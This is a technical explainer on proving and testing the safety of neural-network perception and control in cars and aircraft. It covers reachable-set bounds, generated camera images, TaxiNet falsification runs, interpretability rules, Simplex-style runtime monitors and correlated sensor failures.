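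Any overestimate in the bounds for one step enlarges the starting set for the next. Suppose a controller halves a car's distance from the centre of its lane at every step, so that if x is the car's position measured from the centre, the correction is −x/2. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within half a metre after one step and within a millimetre after ten.

Interval arithmetic, by contrast, gives a range that grows with each step. The position lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier treats them as independent, the next position could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends almost 58 metres on each side of zero. As with the two ReLUs, the calculation ignores the fact that the position and the correction depend on the same x.

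Splitting the 2 metres into 20 cells of 10 centimetres helps here too. A car between 0.9 and 1.0 metres from the centre receives a correction between −0.5 and −0.45, so it ends up between 0.40 and 0.55 metres away. No cell leads further out than 0.55 metres. A car that starts within 1 metre therefore stays within 1 metre forever, and the verifier has found an invariant like the one in the stop-sign proof.

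The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable into 20 intervals gives 400 cells for a state with a position and a heading, and 160,000 for one with four variables.

More frequent control can also make the proof harder. An aircraft that corrects its steering ten times a second normally follows the line better than one that corrects it once a second. But *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that the area that verifiers can prove safe shrinks as the frequency rises, because the same stretch of taxiing takes more steps and each step loosens the bounds.

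Their method works for a controller that steers continuously. In each cell, it fits a linear formula to the network's steering and adds a margin to cover the difference between the two. Standard software for equations of motion can then use the formula in place of the network. A network verifier has to confirm that the margin is wide enough, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that some of these checks were difficult for existing verifiers.

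Geng and colleagues measured how much computation a tighter calculation takes. One of their test systems is a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, using a network that takes 96-by-96-pixel camera images. They computed 20 steps with four methods. The width in the table is the difference between the largest and smallest safety margins that each method could not rule out.

| Method | Average width | Average time per set of starting states |
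|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.96 | 0.13 seconds |
| Straight-line bounds, faster version | 0.62 | 1.9 seconds |
| Straight-line bounds, full CROWN | 0.23 | 98 seconds |
| Star sets, a more flexible geometric shape | 0.21 | 149 seconds |

The analysis uses the faster straight-line method because covering all the starting states takes thousands of such calculations. In four test systems, the pictures and the network caused between 67% and 78% of the slack on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest. Their share was larger for larger sets of starting states, which produce a wider range of pictures.

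Geng and colleagues use this to decide where to split. For each quantity in the state, they cut the set in half, simulate the system from the middle of each half, and compare the controller's commands. They then split along the quantity that changes the commands most. For a cart balancing a pole, this left 8% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when they halved every quantity. For the braking car, 56% remained undecided. Its starting state had only four numbers, so even a simple car with a small network can use up this much computing time.

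### Modelling how the camera forms a picture

These calculations need a formula for the picture at each position, which engineers can sometimes derive from geometry. In an ideal pinhole camera, an object of width W at distance d appears fW/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide appears 25 pixels wide at 30 metres and 24 pixels wide at 31.25 metres. At that range, misjudging the width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.25 metres. An engineer could use this kind of error bound directly in the stop-sign proof.

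In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extend this idea to the camera's full position and orientation. They describe a stop sign as eight flat polygons and calculate which pixels the polygons cover from each viewpoint. They write this calculation as a neural network whose parameters are all derived from the sign and the camera rather than trained. They then use it to train a second network, which estimates the viewpoint with a guaranteed limit on its error. In tests with a real event camera, which records changes in brightness, the estimates of the camera's position relative to a traffic sign stayed within that limit.

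The guarantee holds only if the object is flat, fully visible and of known shape. Two viewpoints that produce the same picture must be close together, and the real picture may differ from the calculated one in only a limited number of pixels. The guarantee also assumes purely black-and-white pictures. A clean stop sign may meet these conditions, but a sign half covered in snow is not fully visible, and the exact shape of a worn taxiway line is unknown.

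When engineers can't model the pictures with geometry, they can train a network to generate them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* did this for the taxiing aircraft in 2021. According to ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, the researchers simplified the problem by using tiny grey pictures and training a generator that takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. They then joined the generator to the controller's network to form a single network with four inputs and one steering output, which a verifier can handle much as it handles ACAS Xu.

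In a study first posted in December 2025, Geng and colleagues removed the two extra numbers and introduced their learned world model, which produces one picture per state. The computed safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the older kind of generator, although part of this gain comes from leaving out changes in light and weather.

A generator can produce accurate pictures and still cause the controller to give the wrong commands. For the mountain car, a generator trained only to match pixels caused an average command error of 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1. When it was also trained to produce the right commands, the error fell to 0.018, although its pictures were slightly less accurate.

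### What a proof about generated pictures proves

A proof with a generator in the loop shows that the machine would be safe if its camera produced the generator's pictures. A real picture will almost never match a generated one in every pixel, so the proof does not strictly apply to the real machine. To transfer it, engineers need a bound on how much the difference can affect the machine's behavior.

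Santa Cruz and colleagues limit the difference in pixels, but this limit may be too strict for a cluttered scene. Another option is to limit the difference in the controller's commands and treat it as a disturbance, like uneven braking in the stop-sign proof. Geng and colleagues report an average command error of 0.025 for the braking car, on a scale from 0 to 1, but a proof requires a bound on the largest error, which they did not give. Simulated journeys with their generator also differed from those with recorded pictures by 4.45% of the range of possible states, compared with less than 1% in the three other systems. They state that their certificates apply only to the system with the generator.

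Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, had earlier called a generator's accuracy "a major falsifiable assumption" and tried to avoid using a generator. They trained small networks to imitate the image-based controller from the state instead of the image, and computed reachable sets for these networks. They then ran both controllers from the same starting states, used conformal prediction to bound the difference, and widened the reachable sets by that amount. The widened sets hold for the original controller with a chosen probability, provided that its starting states are drawn in the same way as those used in the comparison. The method also assumes that each state always produces the same image, so it does not cover unmodelled changes in light.

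Verifying the system on generated pictures is useful for finding faults even without a limit on how much those pictures differ from real ones. If the verifier finds an unsafe journey, engineers can recreate it with a real camera and check whether the fault is real.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues organised had 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems. The table lists some of the networks.

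| Task | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small pictures with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sorting small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generating a picture of a vehicle and estimating its distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classifying photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

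The verifiers faced problems of these sizes but did not solve all of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The problems for VGG-16, for example, range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly. In another benchmark, which concerns a robot's camera indoors, the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Boeing's larger taxiing network, with two million weights, would be an ordinary size for this competition, but engineers would still need a description of the pictures it may receive.

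Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a picture classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It classified 83.5% of unchanged pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of them a verifier could prove the answer correct under all permitted changes. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, the verifier failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds for 5% of 60,000 problems.

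Verifiers are software and may contain bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its problems have known answers that expose faulty verifiers. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote most of the second-placed verifier, vibecheck, over two months.

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the result of every operation, so a network that satisfies a limit by a tiny amount in the proof may violate it on the car's processor. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding.

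For larger networks, some tools use sampling instead. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can also analyse closed loops. The paper applies it to TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures, using 9,230 samples for each of three properties. Each check took about two minutes and passed. A pass gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way produce outputs inside the computed range. Up to one input in a thousand may produce outputs outside it, which at ten pictures a second could mean one every 100 seconds.

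NNV3 can't yet handle attention, the mechanism that modern language and vision models use to relate different parts of their input. Some other verifiers can, but the competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers shrank them to make the problems manageable. The driving model Alpamayo R1 has 10 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as VGG-16.

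## Finding failures and regaining engineering knowledge

Even when a network is too large to verify, engineers can put it in a simulated car and look for situations in which the car breaks its safety requirement. Falsification automates this search and does not need access to the network's weights. If engineers describe each situation in their own terms, such as the time of day or the distance from the centre line, they can also learn from the failures what the network handles badly.

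### Scoring each run

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat falsification as a minimisation problem. Let x be the conditions of a simulated run, such as the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles. Let c(x) measure how safely the run went, with negative values for a violation. Falsification then means searching for the x that minimises c(x).

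For the taxiing aircraft, which Boeing wanted to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, c could be 1.5 minus the largest distance from the line, in metres, during the run. An aircraft that strays by 0.2 metres scores 1.3, one that strays by 1.4 metres scores 0.1, and one that strays by 4 metres scores −2.5. A pass or fail result would treat the first two runs alike, but with a score the search can try more scenes like the one that nearly failed. Engineers can write more complicated requirements in temporal logic, a notation that can express conditions such as "always" or "within ten seconds". Software then calculates a similar score, called the robustness of the run.

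Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can change abruptly from one scene to the next, which makes it hard to minimise. The lowest score may also come from a scene that would almost never happen, such as another driver breaking every traffic law to hit the car. Penalising unlikely conditions steers the search towards plausible failures.

### 4,000 taxiing runs

Fremont and colleagues applied this approach to Boeing's aircraft in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They described each scene with six parameters: the aircraft's offset from the centre line, its distance along the runway, its heading, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion for 30 seconds. Because a run could start up to 8 metres from the line and 30 degrees off course, the aircraft had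 ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line, after which it had to stay there.

Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

Boeing had not told the university researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they had to find the network's weaknesses from the runs by plotting the score against each parameter. The aircraft did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, with a typical score of around −30. This happened because another runway, visible on the airport map, crosses there and obscures the painted markings.

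The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m. the aircraft did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness couldn't be the cause, since the network did very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues looked through pictures from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They also saw that clouds made the shadow much fainter. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with the simulator's shadows switched off, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

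They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering law. An engineer can act on a finding like this, for example by moving the camera or keeping the system off on clear afternoons.

Retraining on new pictures from the simulator helped a great deal, although the training sets were no larger than the original one.

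| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the parameters | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The retrained networks no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but the crossing remained a problem. Even the network retrained with extra pictures from that area typically let the aircraft drift several metres off the line there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway.

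Knowing the cause of a failure did not always lead to a fix. In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues continued training the network that had learned from random scenes, using 20% more pictures. Adding more random scenes raised its success rate from 82% to 85%, but adding only pictures of the crossing lowered it to 73%. They call their best version's 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

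A guided search can find such a failure-prone region without first mapping where failures occur. Fremont and colleagues used a sampler that repeatedly shifts its probabilities towards scenes where the system has failed. After about 1,200 runs with a retrained network, 79% of the sampled starting points were between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, compared with 10% under random sampling.

### Picking out the errors that matter

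Many of a network's errors are harmless, so engineers waste effort if they look for any picture it misreads. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use a model of the rest of the machine to find the errors that could cause an accident. They simulate the machine once with a classifier that is always right and once with a classifier that is always wrong. The search needs to examine the real network only in situations that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second. Any other situation is either unsafe even with the perfect classifier, so the danger has another cause, or safe whatever the network answers.

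Dreossi and colleagues' test case was a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres, and beyond that the car relies on a camera and an image classifier for an early warning, so the search for failures could exclude every picture of a vehicle closer than 30 metres. They described each remaining picture with three numbers: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They then spread 1,000 test pictures evenly over the possible values.

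AlexNet, an early image classifier, often missed a vehicle in the middle of the road in dim pictures. When it did, a car that started 40 metres away at 25 mph crashed, but one that started 45 metres away at the same speed stopped in time. At 27 mph, the car crashed from 45 metres too, but not when the other vehicle was at the side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it. Inception-v3, a newer classifier, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the radar covers that distance.

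In a second simulator, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to detect cows on the road. It was right on 95% of held-out pictures. When they drove the car towards cows in the poses and colours that the network misclassified, the car hit the cow in most runs.

The method can miss situations that are safe with both extreme classifiers but unsafe with a real one whose errors vary over time. A classifier that switches between answers can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. In the Tempe crash, for example, the software discarded the woman's past positions each time her label changed.

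### When the search finds nothing

Engineers can't prove anything from a search that finds no failure unless they can also show how much it covered. If a failure occurs in one scene in 10,000, then 4,000 random runs have a 67% chance of missing it. Corso and colleagues note that proving the absence of failures by sampling may take an impractical or even infinite number of runs.

Random sampling supports a statistical claim. If 4,000 random runs produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence, for scenes drawn in the same way. The rule doesn't apply to a guided search, because it chooses each scene based on earlier results. A guided search is better at finding failures, but when it finds none, the result is harder to interpret.

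Covering the scenes with a grid takes a lot of simulation time. Ten values for each of TaxiNet's six parameters give a million runs, which would take 347 days at 30 seconds each on one simulator running in real time. Engineers would also need a limit on how much the score can change between neighbouring points. If they knew, for example, that moving the starting position by a metre could never change the score by more than 0.2, a run with a score of 0.6 would cover 3 metres on either side. Nobody has such a limit for a perception network in a closed loop, and at the runway crossing the score drops by about 30 within a short distance.

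A grid also covers only the parameters on the list. Fremont and colleagues first included a tyre mark on the runway, then dropped it because its effect was negligible. They could test its effect only because they had thought to include it. Mitra and colleagues likewise doubt that simulation alone can provide enough confidence to deploy a safety-critical system.

### Rules from a network's internal values

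Engineers who have the weights can also look for readable patterns inside the network. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that finds them with a method from *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The check that rejected pictures TaxiNet was likely to misread used rules of the same kind.

The tool runs many pictures through the network and records the values of the units in one of the last layers. The engineer labels each picture for a property of interest, such as whether the network answered correctly or whether the picture contains a shadow. A decision-tree algorithm then looks for thresholds on these values that separate the pictures with the property from those without it. A typical rule is "if unit 9 is at most 0.34 and unit 15 is at most 0.68, the property is present". The tool keeps only rules that are never wrong on the pictures used to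 learn them.

A rule is judged on new pictures by its precision, the share of pictures satisfying the rule that have the property, and its recall, the share of pictures with the property that satisfy the rule. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Gopinath and colleagues found a 12-condition rule for the digit 5 with a precision of 100% and a recall of 78%. A solver then took 15 seconds to prove that the network answers "5" for every input in a box around the pictures that satisfy the rule. The proof does not show that "5" is the correct answer, and it would still hold if the box contained a badly written 6.

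*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results of a TaxiNet study that used features that matter to people who work with aircraft. Every rule had 100% precision on the training pictures, but the figures for new pictures were very different.

| Feature | Precision on new pictures | Recall on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow present | 100% | 69% |
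| Centre line present | 93% | 100% |
| Aircraft left of the line | 100% | 75% |
| Aircraft on the line | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| No skid marks | 0% | 0% |

The rule for "no skid marks" probably failed because only five training pictures satisfied it. The shadow rule is good evidence that shadows can be recognised from the network's internal values, but it doesn't show that they spoil the position estimate. Fremont and colleagues established this by switching the shadows off.

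Formica and colleagues could not repeat the TaxiNet study because Boeing owns the network and its data. They tested the method on handwritten digits and on tissue samples from lymphoma patients, and the average precision was above 99% on both. These tests were easier because the features were the classes that the networks had learned to tell apart, or groups of those classes, and the tissue set contained only samples that a network had classified with more than 95% confidence. The result is weak evidence that rules for shadows or skid marks will be reliable.

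Gopinath and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, which they used to tell cars from trucks. One rule for predicting correct answers was 67% precise on new pictures, and one for predicting errors was 36% precise, though both had been perfect in training. The published precision and recall figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the test pictures correctly and 49 incorrectly. The rules were therefore hardly better than labelling every answer "correct", which would have been right 67% of the time, or every answer "wrong", which would have been right 33% of the time. They came from about 350 pictures with 263,168 internal values each, and with so many values to choose from, an algorithm can easily find a few that fit by chance.

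### Decision trees in place of a controller

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani and colleagues, 2018) presents VIPER, a method for turning a learned controller into a decision tree. A decision tree is a flow chart of simple comparisons, such as "is the speed above 18 m/s?", that lead to an action.

*MAVIPER* (2022) describes the method and extends it to several interacting agents. The tree controls a simulated machine, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches. The algorithm adds these examples to its data and grows a new tree. The tree has to be in control because its mistakes take the machine to states that the network would never have reached.

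VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a wrong action is costly. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is what remains of it if the next action is a. For the stop-sign car at 20 m/s, the weight is close to zero at 200 metres, where a tenth of a second of the wrong action hardly matters. At 34 metres the weight is large, because accelerating there means running past the sign.

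Bastani and colleagues judged their trees by size and reward. The trees earned a perfect reward in each case they report, and were about a tenth the size of those from an older method. A tree can earn a perfect reward while sometimes choosing different actions from the network. That difference would be a serious flaw if the tree were used to explain the network, but engineers can install the tree and discard the network. A proof about the tree then applies to the real controller.

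*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER can grow trees with too many branches for people to work through. In the stop-sign example, the exact braking rule is a single inequality whose boundary is the curve d = v²/2b. Each comparison in the tree tests only one quantity, so the tree has to approximate the curve with steps. With one step for every 2 m/s, a car at 18 m/s has to use the threshold for 20 m/s and brakes at 33.3 metres when it needs only 27. Smaller steps reduce this extra distance but add branches.

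This kind of tree suits a controller that receives speed and distance, because an engineer can interpret thresholds on those quantities. A threshold on one of TaxiNet's 216,000 colour values would mean nothing to an engineer, so the perception network stays a black box.

### Translating internal values into words

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to describe a perception network in words. CLIP converts pictures and sentences into vectors of 512 numbers, and it has been trained so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. The network under study, ResNet18, sorts pictures into ten classes such as truck, ship and frog. Just before its last layer, it also represents each picture as a vector of 512 numbers.

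Mangal and colleagues fitted a formula that converts ResNet18's representation of an image into CLIP's. Engineers can then compare the converted representation with CLIP's representations of "wheels" and "ears", and require that it be closer to "wheels" whenever ResNet18 classifies the image as a truck.

On test pictures, the formula accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers. Mangal and colleagues also listed 522 comparisons that people would expect to hold, such as "wheels" ranking above "wings" for a truck, and counted how often each one did. For trucks, most held at high rates, except those involving text on the vehicle.

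They then tried to prove some of the comparisons for whole regions of internal values. Each attempt took seconds, because it involved only the fitted formula and ResNet18's last layer. But the comparisons held only in small regions, and the few regions where all of them held each contained just one possible input.

### Making explanations predict something

A plausible explanation can be wrong. People readily accept that a network recognises trucks by their wheels, because they would do the same, but the converted numbers might reflect what usually appears in pictures of trucks rather than what ResNet18 uses to classify them.

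ResNet18 classified a picture of a ship as a frog. CLIP classified the same picture correctly, but it answered "frog" when it worked from ResNet18's converted numbers. Mangal and colleagues treat this as evidence that the conversion is imperfect. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) treat the same pattern as evidence that the conversion is working and that the layers before ResNet18's last one misread the ship. Either explanation could be true, and we could not tell which is correct from more pictures of the same kind.

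A better test uses the explanation to predict something engineers can check. Hu and colleagues' method attributes each error either to the last layer or to the layers before it. To test it this way, they planted faults by randomising a few of ResNet18's weights in a known place, then checked whether the method found that place.

| Where they planted the fault | Errors attributed to the earlier layers | Errors attributed to the last layer |
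|---|---|---|
| Throughout the earlier layers | 4,271 | 405 |
| In the last layer | 101 | 4,571 |
| In one block of the earlier layers | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method was right for 91% of errors in the first case and 98% in the second. When the fault was in a single block, it was wrong for 72% of errors, which would have led an engineer who trusted it to try to repair the wrong part of the network.

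Hu and colleagues also used the concepts to predict which of ResNet18's answers were wrong. Their introduction gives an accuracy of about 80%, but in their results the method caught only 16.3% of errors overall, while accepting 95.1% of correct answers. They report that it caught between 50% and 100% of errors in individual classes. Those figures can't average to 16.3%, so the overall figure must come from a different calculation or be wrong. The test set also contained only about 40 errors.

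The shadow explanation for TaxiNet passed a much stricter test, because it correctly predicted what would happen without the shadows, and that prediction could easily have been wrong. Engineers can test any explanation in a similar way by using it to pick new scenes that should be dangerous or safe before running them. The original TaxiNet failed in 45% of random runs, so an explanation is useful only if the system fails much more often than that in the scenes marked dangerous and much less often in those marked safe. The results would still apply only to the simulator, and engineers would have to repeat the test with a real camera.

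### Readable interfaces or end-to-end learning

Engineers can avoid some of this investigation by designing the system to produce information they can read. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that learned components pass on an explicit description of the scene, listing the objects, their properties, their relative positions and how they change over time. Large pretrained models could help produce this description but would not control the machine directly.

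Zheng and colleagues want the perception component to supply more than a label such as "pedestrian". It should also give its evidence, the place and time to which the label applies, an estimate of the uncertainty and the conditions in which the answer is reliable, and it must be able to report "unknown". A contract records what the component assumes, for example about the weather or sensor quality, and what its output should satisfy. Engineers could then use the same terms in their requirements, tests and proofs. A large model may draft these contracts, but other tools have to check the drafts.

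Zheng and colleagues accept that information can be lost at every boundary between parts, which is the main argument for end-to-end learning. Suppose a detector lists only objects rated at least 50% likely to be real. A shape at the kerb with a 40% chance of being a child would be left off, and the car would drive on as if the kerb were empty. A network trained to drive directly from pixels could learn to slow down. It could also learn to use cues that no engineer specified, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone.

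Errors can also build up along a chain of separate parts. If detection, prediction and planning each handle 99% of situations correctly, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chain handles only 97%. Separate training can make this worse, because a prediction model trained on perfect object positions has not been trained on the detector's mistakes. Joint training trains each part on the others' actual outputs and adjusts all of them according to how well the car drives, so perception improves most where its errors affect the driving. Ordinary accuracy scores don't provide this guidance, because missing a vehicle at 5 metres lowers them as much as missing one at 40. In the emergency-braking study, only missing the distant vehicle led to a crash.

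A better interface would prevent some of this loss. For example, the detector could pass on the shape at the kerb with its 40% probability. But engineers have to specify and check everything they add to the interface. Nobody knows how to write a contract for a pedestrian's attention, although one for the distance to a stop sign fits on one line.

End-to-end learning also rules out the test that traced TaxiNet's failures to the network, because an end-to-end system has no estimated position to replace with the true one. The Tempe crash is evidence both for and against readable interfaces, because readable labels helped investigators reconstruct it, but the interface also included the rule that discarded the woman's tracking history.

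Some designs combine the two approaches. Developers can train perception and planning together, using driving errors to adjust both, and still penalise the perception part when it gets an object's position wrong. Two other examples are Waymo's system, which outputs objects in a form that can be checked, and Corsi and colleagues' robot, which contains a small verified network.

In a combined design, engineers need to know whether the planner depends on the readable output. If the planner receives only a list of objects, a contract on that list can support a safety proof. If it also receives thousands of internal values, the list is just another explanation, and the planner may rely on something else even when the list is accurate. Engineers can test this by removing a pedestrian from the list, or moving one by two metres, and seeing whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, a proof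 about the list won't cover the car's behaviour.

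## Guarding the system in operation and arguing that it is safe

A learned component will sometimes be wrong in use, even after proofs, bounds and thousands of simulated runs, so engineers also try to build machines that stay safe when this happens. A common design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller that typically brings the machine to a halt, and a monitor that switches between them. The learned controller runs the machine until the monitor detects that the next step could lead to a state from which the safe controller could not recover.

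### The stop-sign car with a learned driver

For the stop-sign car, the safe controller applies the brakes. It can recover from any state in which v² ≤ 2bd, and the monitor is the test that the car had to pass before accelerating. At 20 m/s, the learned controller may give any command, from full braking to full acceleration, while the sign is at least 36.0 metres away. When the sign is closer than that, the monitor brakes. The original proof covers this car without changes.

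Engineers can give the learned controller more freedom by checking each command separately. A car holding 20 m/s for a tenth of a second travels 2.0 metres and then needs 33.3 metres to stop, so it may hold that speed until it is 35.3 metres from the sign. At 35.5 metres, the monitor would block acceleration but let the car hold its speed. Zheng and colleagues call this shielding. They would switch to the safe controller in more serious cases, such as when an assumption behind the learned controller no longer holds.

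The learned controller's freedom also depends on how accurately engineers know the recovery region. If the brakes can deliver anywhere from 5 to 7 m/s², a fixed monitor must allow for 5 and take over about 43 metres before the sign. A monitor that could detect that the brakes currently deliver 7 could wait until about 31 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to mobile robots that follow a path. Its system calculates the recovery region during operation and chooses between several safe controllers. The system stayed safe under injected faults and also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

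### Where the monitor gets the distance

The monitor also needs a value for d. Suppose it uses the same camera and network as the learned controller, and the network outputs 60 metres when the sign is 30 metres away. The monitor then allows a car travelling at 20 m/s to accelerate, although the car already needs 33.3 metres to stop.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a general version of this problem. They represent the software as a graph whose arrows show how a fault in one part can spread to another. Suppose an early image-processing stage feeds both the learned obstacle detector and the safety check on that detector. When the stage and the detector are both faulty, the probability of an unsafe command is f₁f₃, where f₁ is the probability that the detector's fault reaches the driving command and f₃ is the probability that the stage's fault reaches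 the safety check. If f₁ and f₃ are both one half, the probability of an unsafe command is one quarter, whereas with a separate, working safety check it would be zero.

Their own safety check uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and an ordinary geometric algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height h at distance x if

h ≥ kx + c,

where k and c depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. With made-up values of k = 0.02 and c = 0.1 metres, it would detect a one-metre obstacle out to 45 metres and a half-metre obstacle out to 20 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within those distances from 23.2 m/s and 15.5 m/s respectively, ignoring any delay before it brakes. The smallest obstacle that engineers want to cover therefore determines the car's top speed.

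The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either standing still or moving away. It does not hold for obstacles that cross the car's path, so it would not have covered the woman in Tempe. This check also can't recognize a stop sign. The stop-sign car could instead get d from a map of sign positions and a satellite receiver, with the monitor's threshold raised by the largest possible error in that distance.

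A car that brakes hard for every obstacle in view would be unpleasant to ride in. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety check use the learned system's lane markings. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. They show that this keeps the original guarantee as long as the lane markings are right, because neither the obstacle detector nor the lane detector depends on the other.

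"Independent" has a weaker meaning here than in statistics. In the driving system, a single network produces both the lane markings and the obstacle list from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds the other, but low sun could make both wrong at once. The guarantee does not cover that case, and the risk is then higher than if the safety check had ignored the lane markings.

### Two sensors with a shared cause

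Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle in 1 encounter out of 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray from a lorry, and that the rest are independent. The probability that both miss becomes

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

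This is about 50 times the figure for independent misses, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. The table shows how much some possible improvements would help.

| Design | Probability that every sensor misses |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, 5% of misses shared | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A third sensor, with the shared causes affecting all three | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two sensors, 1% of misses shared | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
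| Two sensors, each ten times as reliable, 5% of misses shared | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

A third sensor hardly helps if the spray that blinds the other two blinds it too. Making each sensor ten times as reliable then reduces the risk tenfold, whereas it would reduce the risk a hundredfold if the sensors failed independently. Bansal and colleagues recommend combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor because these share fewer causes of failure.

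Engineers also have to measure the fraction of camera misses that the lidar shares. By the rule of three, they need about 60 camera misses, none shared with the lidar, to show with 95% confidence that this fraction is below 5%. If the camera misses once per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 60,000 encounters.

A second sensor also adds false alarms, because a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for every false detection from either one.

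### Monitors for unfamiliar pictures

When no other sensor measures the quantity that matters, engineers can monitor the network itself and reject its output if the input image is unfamiliar or the network's internal values are abnormal, as TaxiNet's image check does.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft:

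- The flight-path monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the range approved for landing.
- The picture monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and how varied the pixels are, and rejects pictures with extreme values compared with the training set.
- The internal-value monitor records the values in one of the network's last layers when its answers are correct, and rejects answers that come with values outside those ranges.

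The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The network made an error on 20.2% of them. All figures in the table are percentages of the whole test set.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Flight path | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Picture | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
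| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

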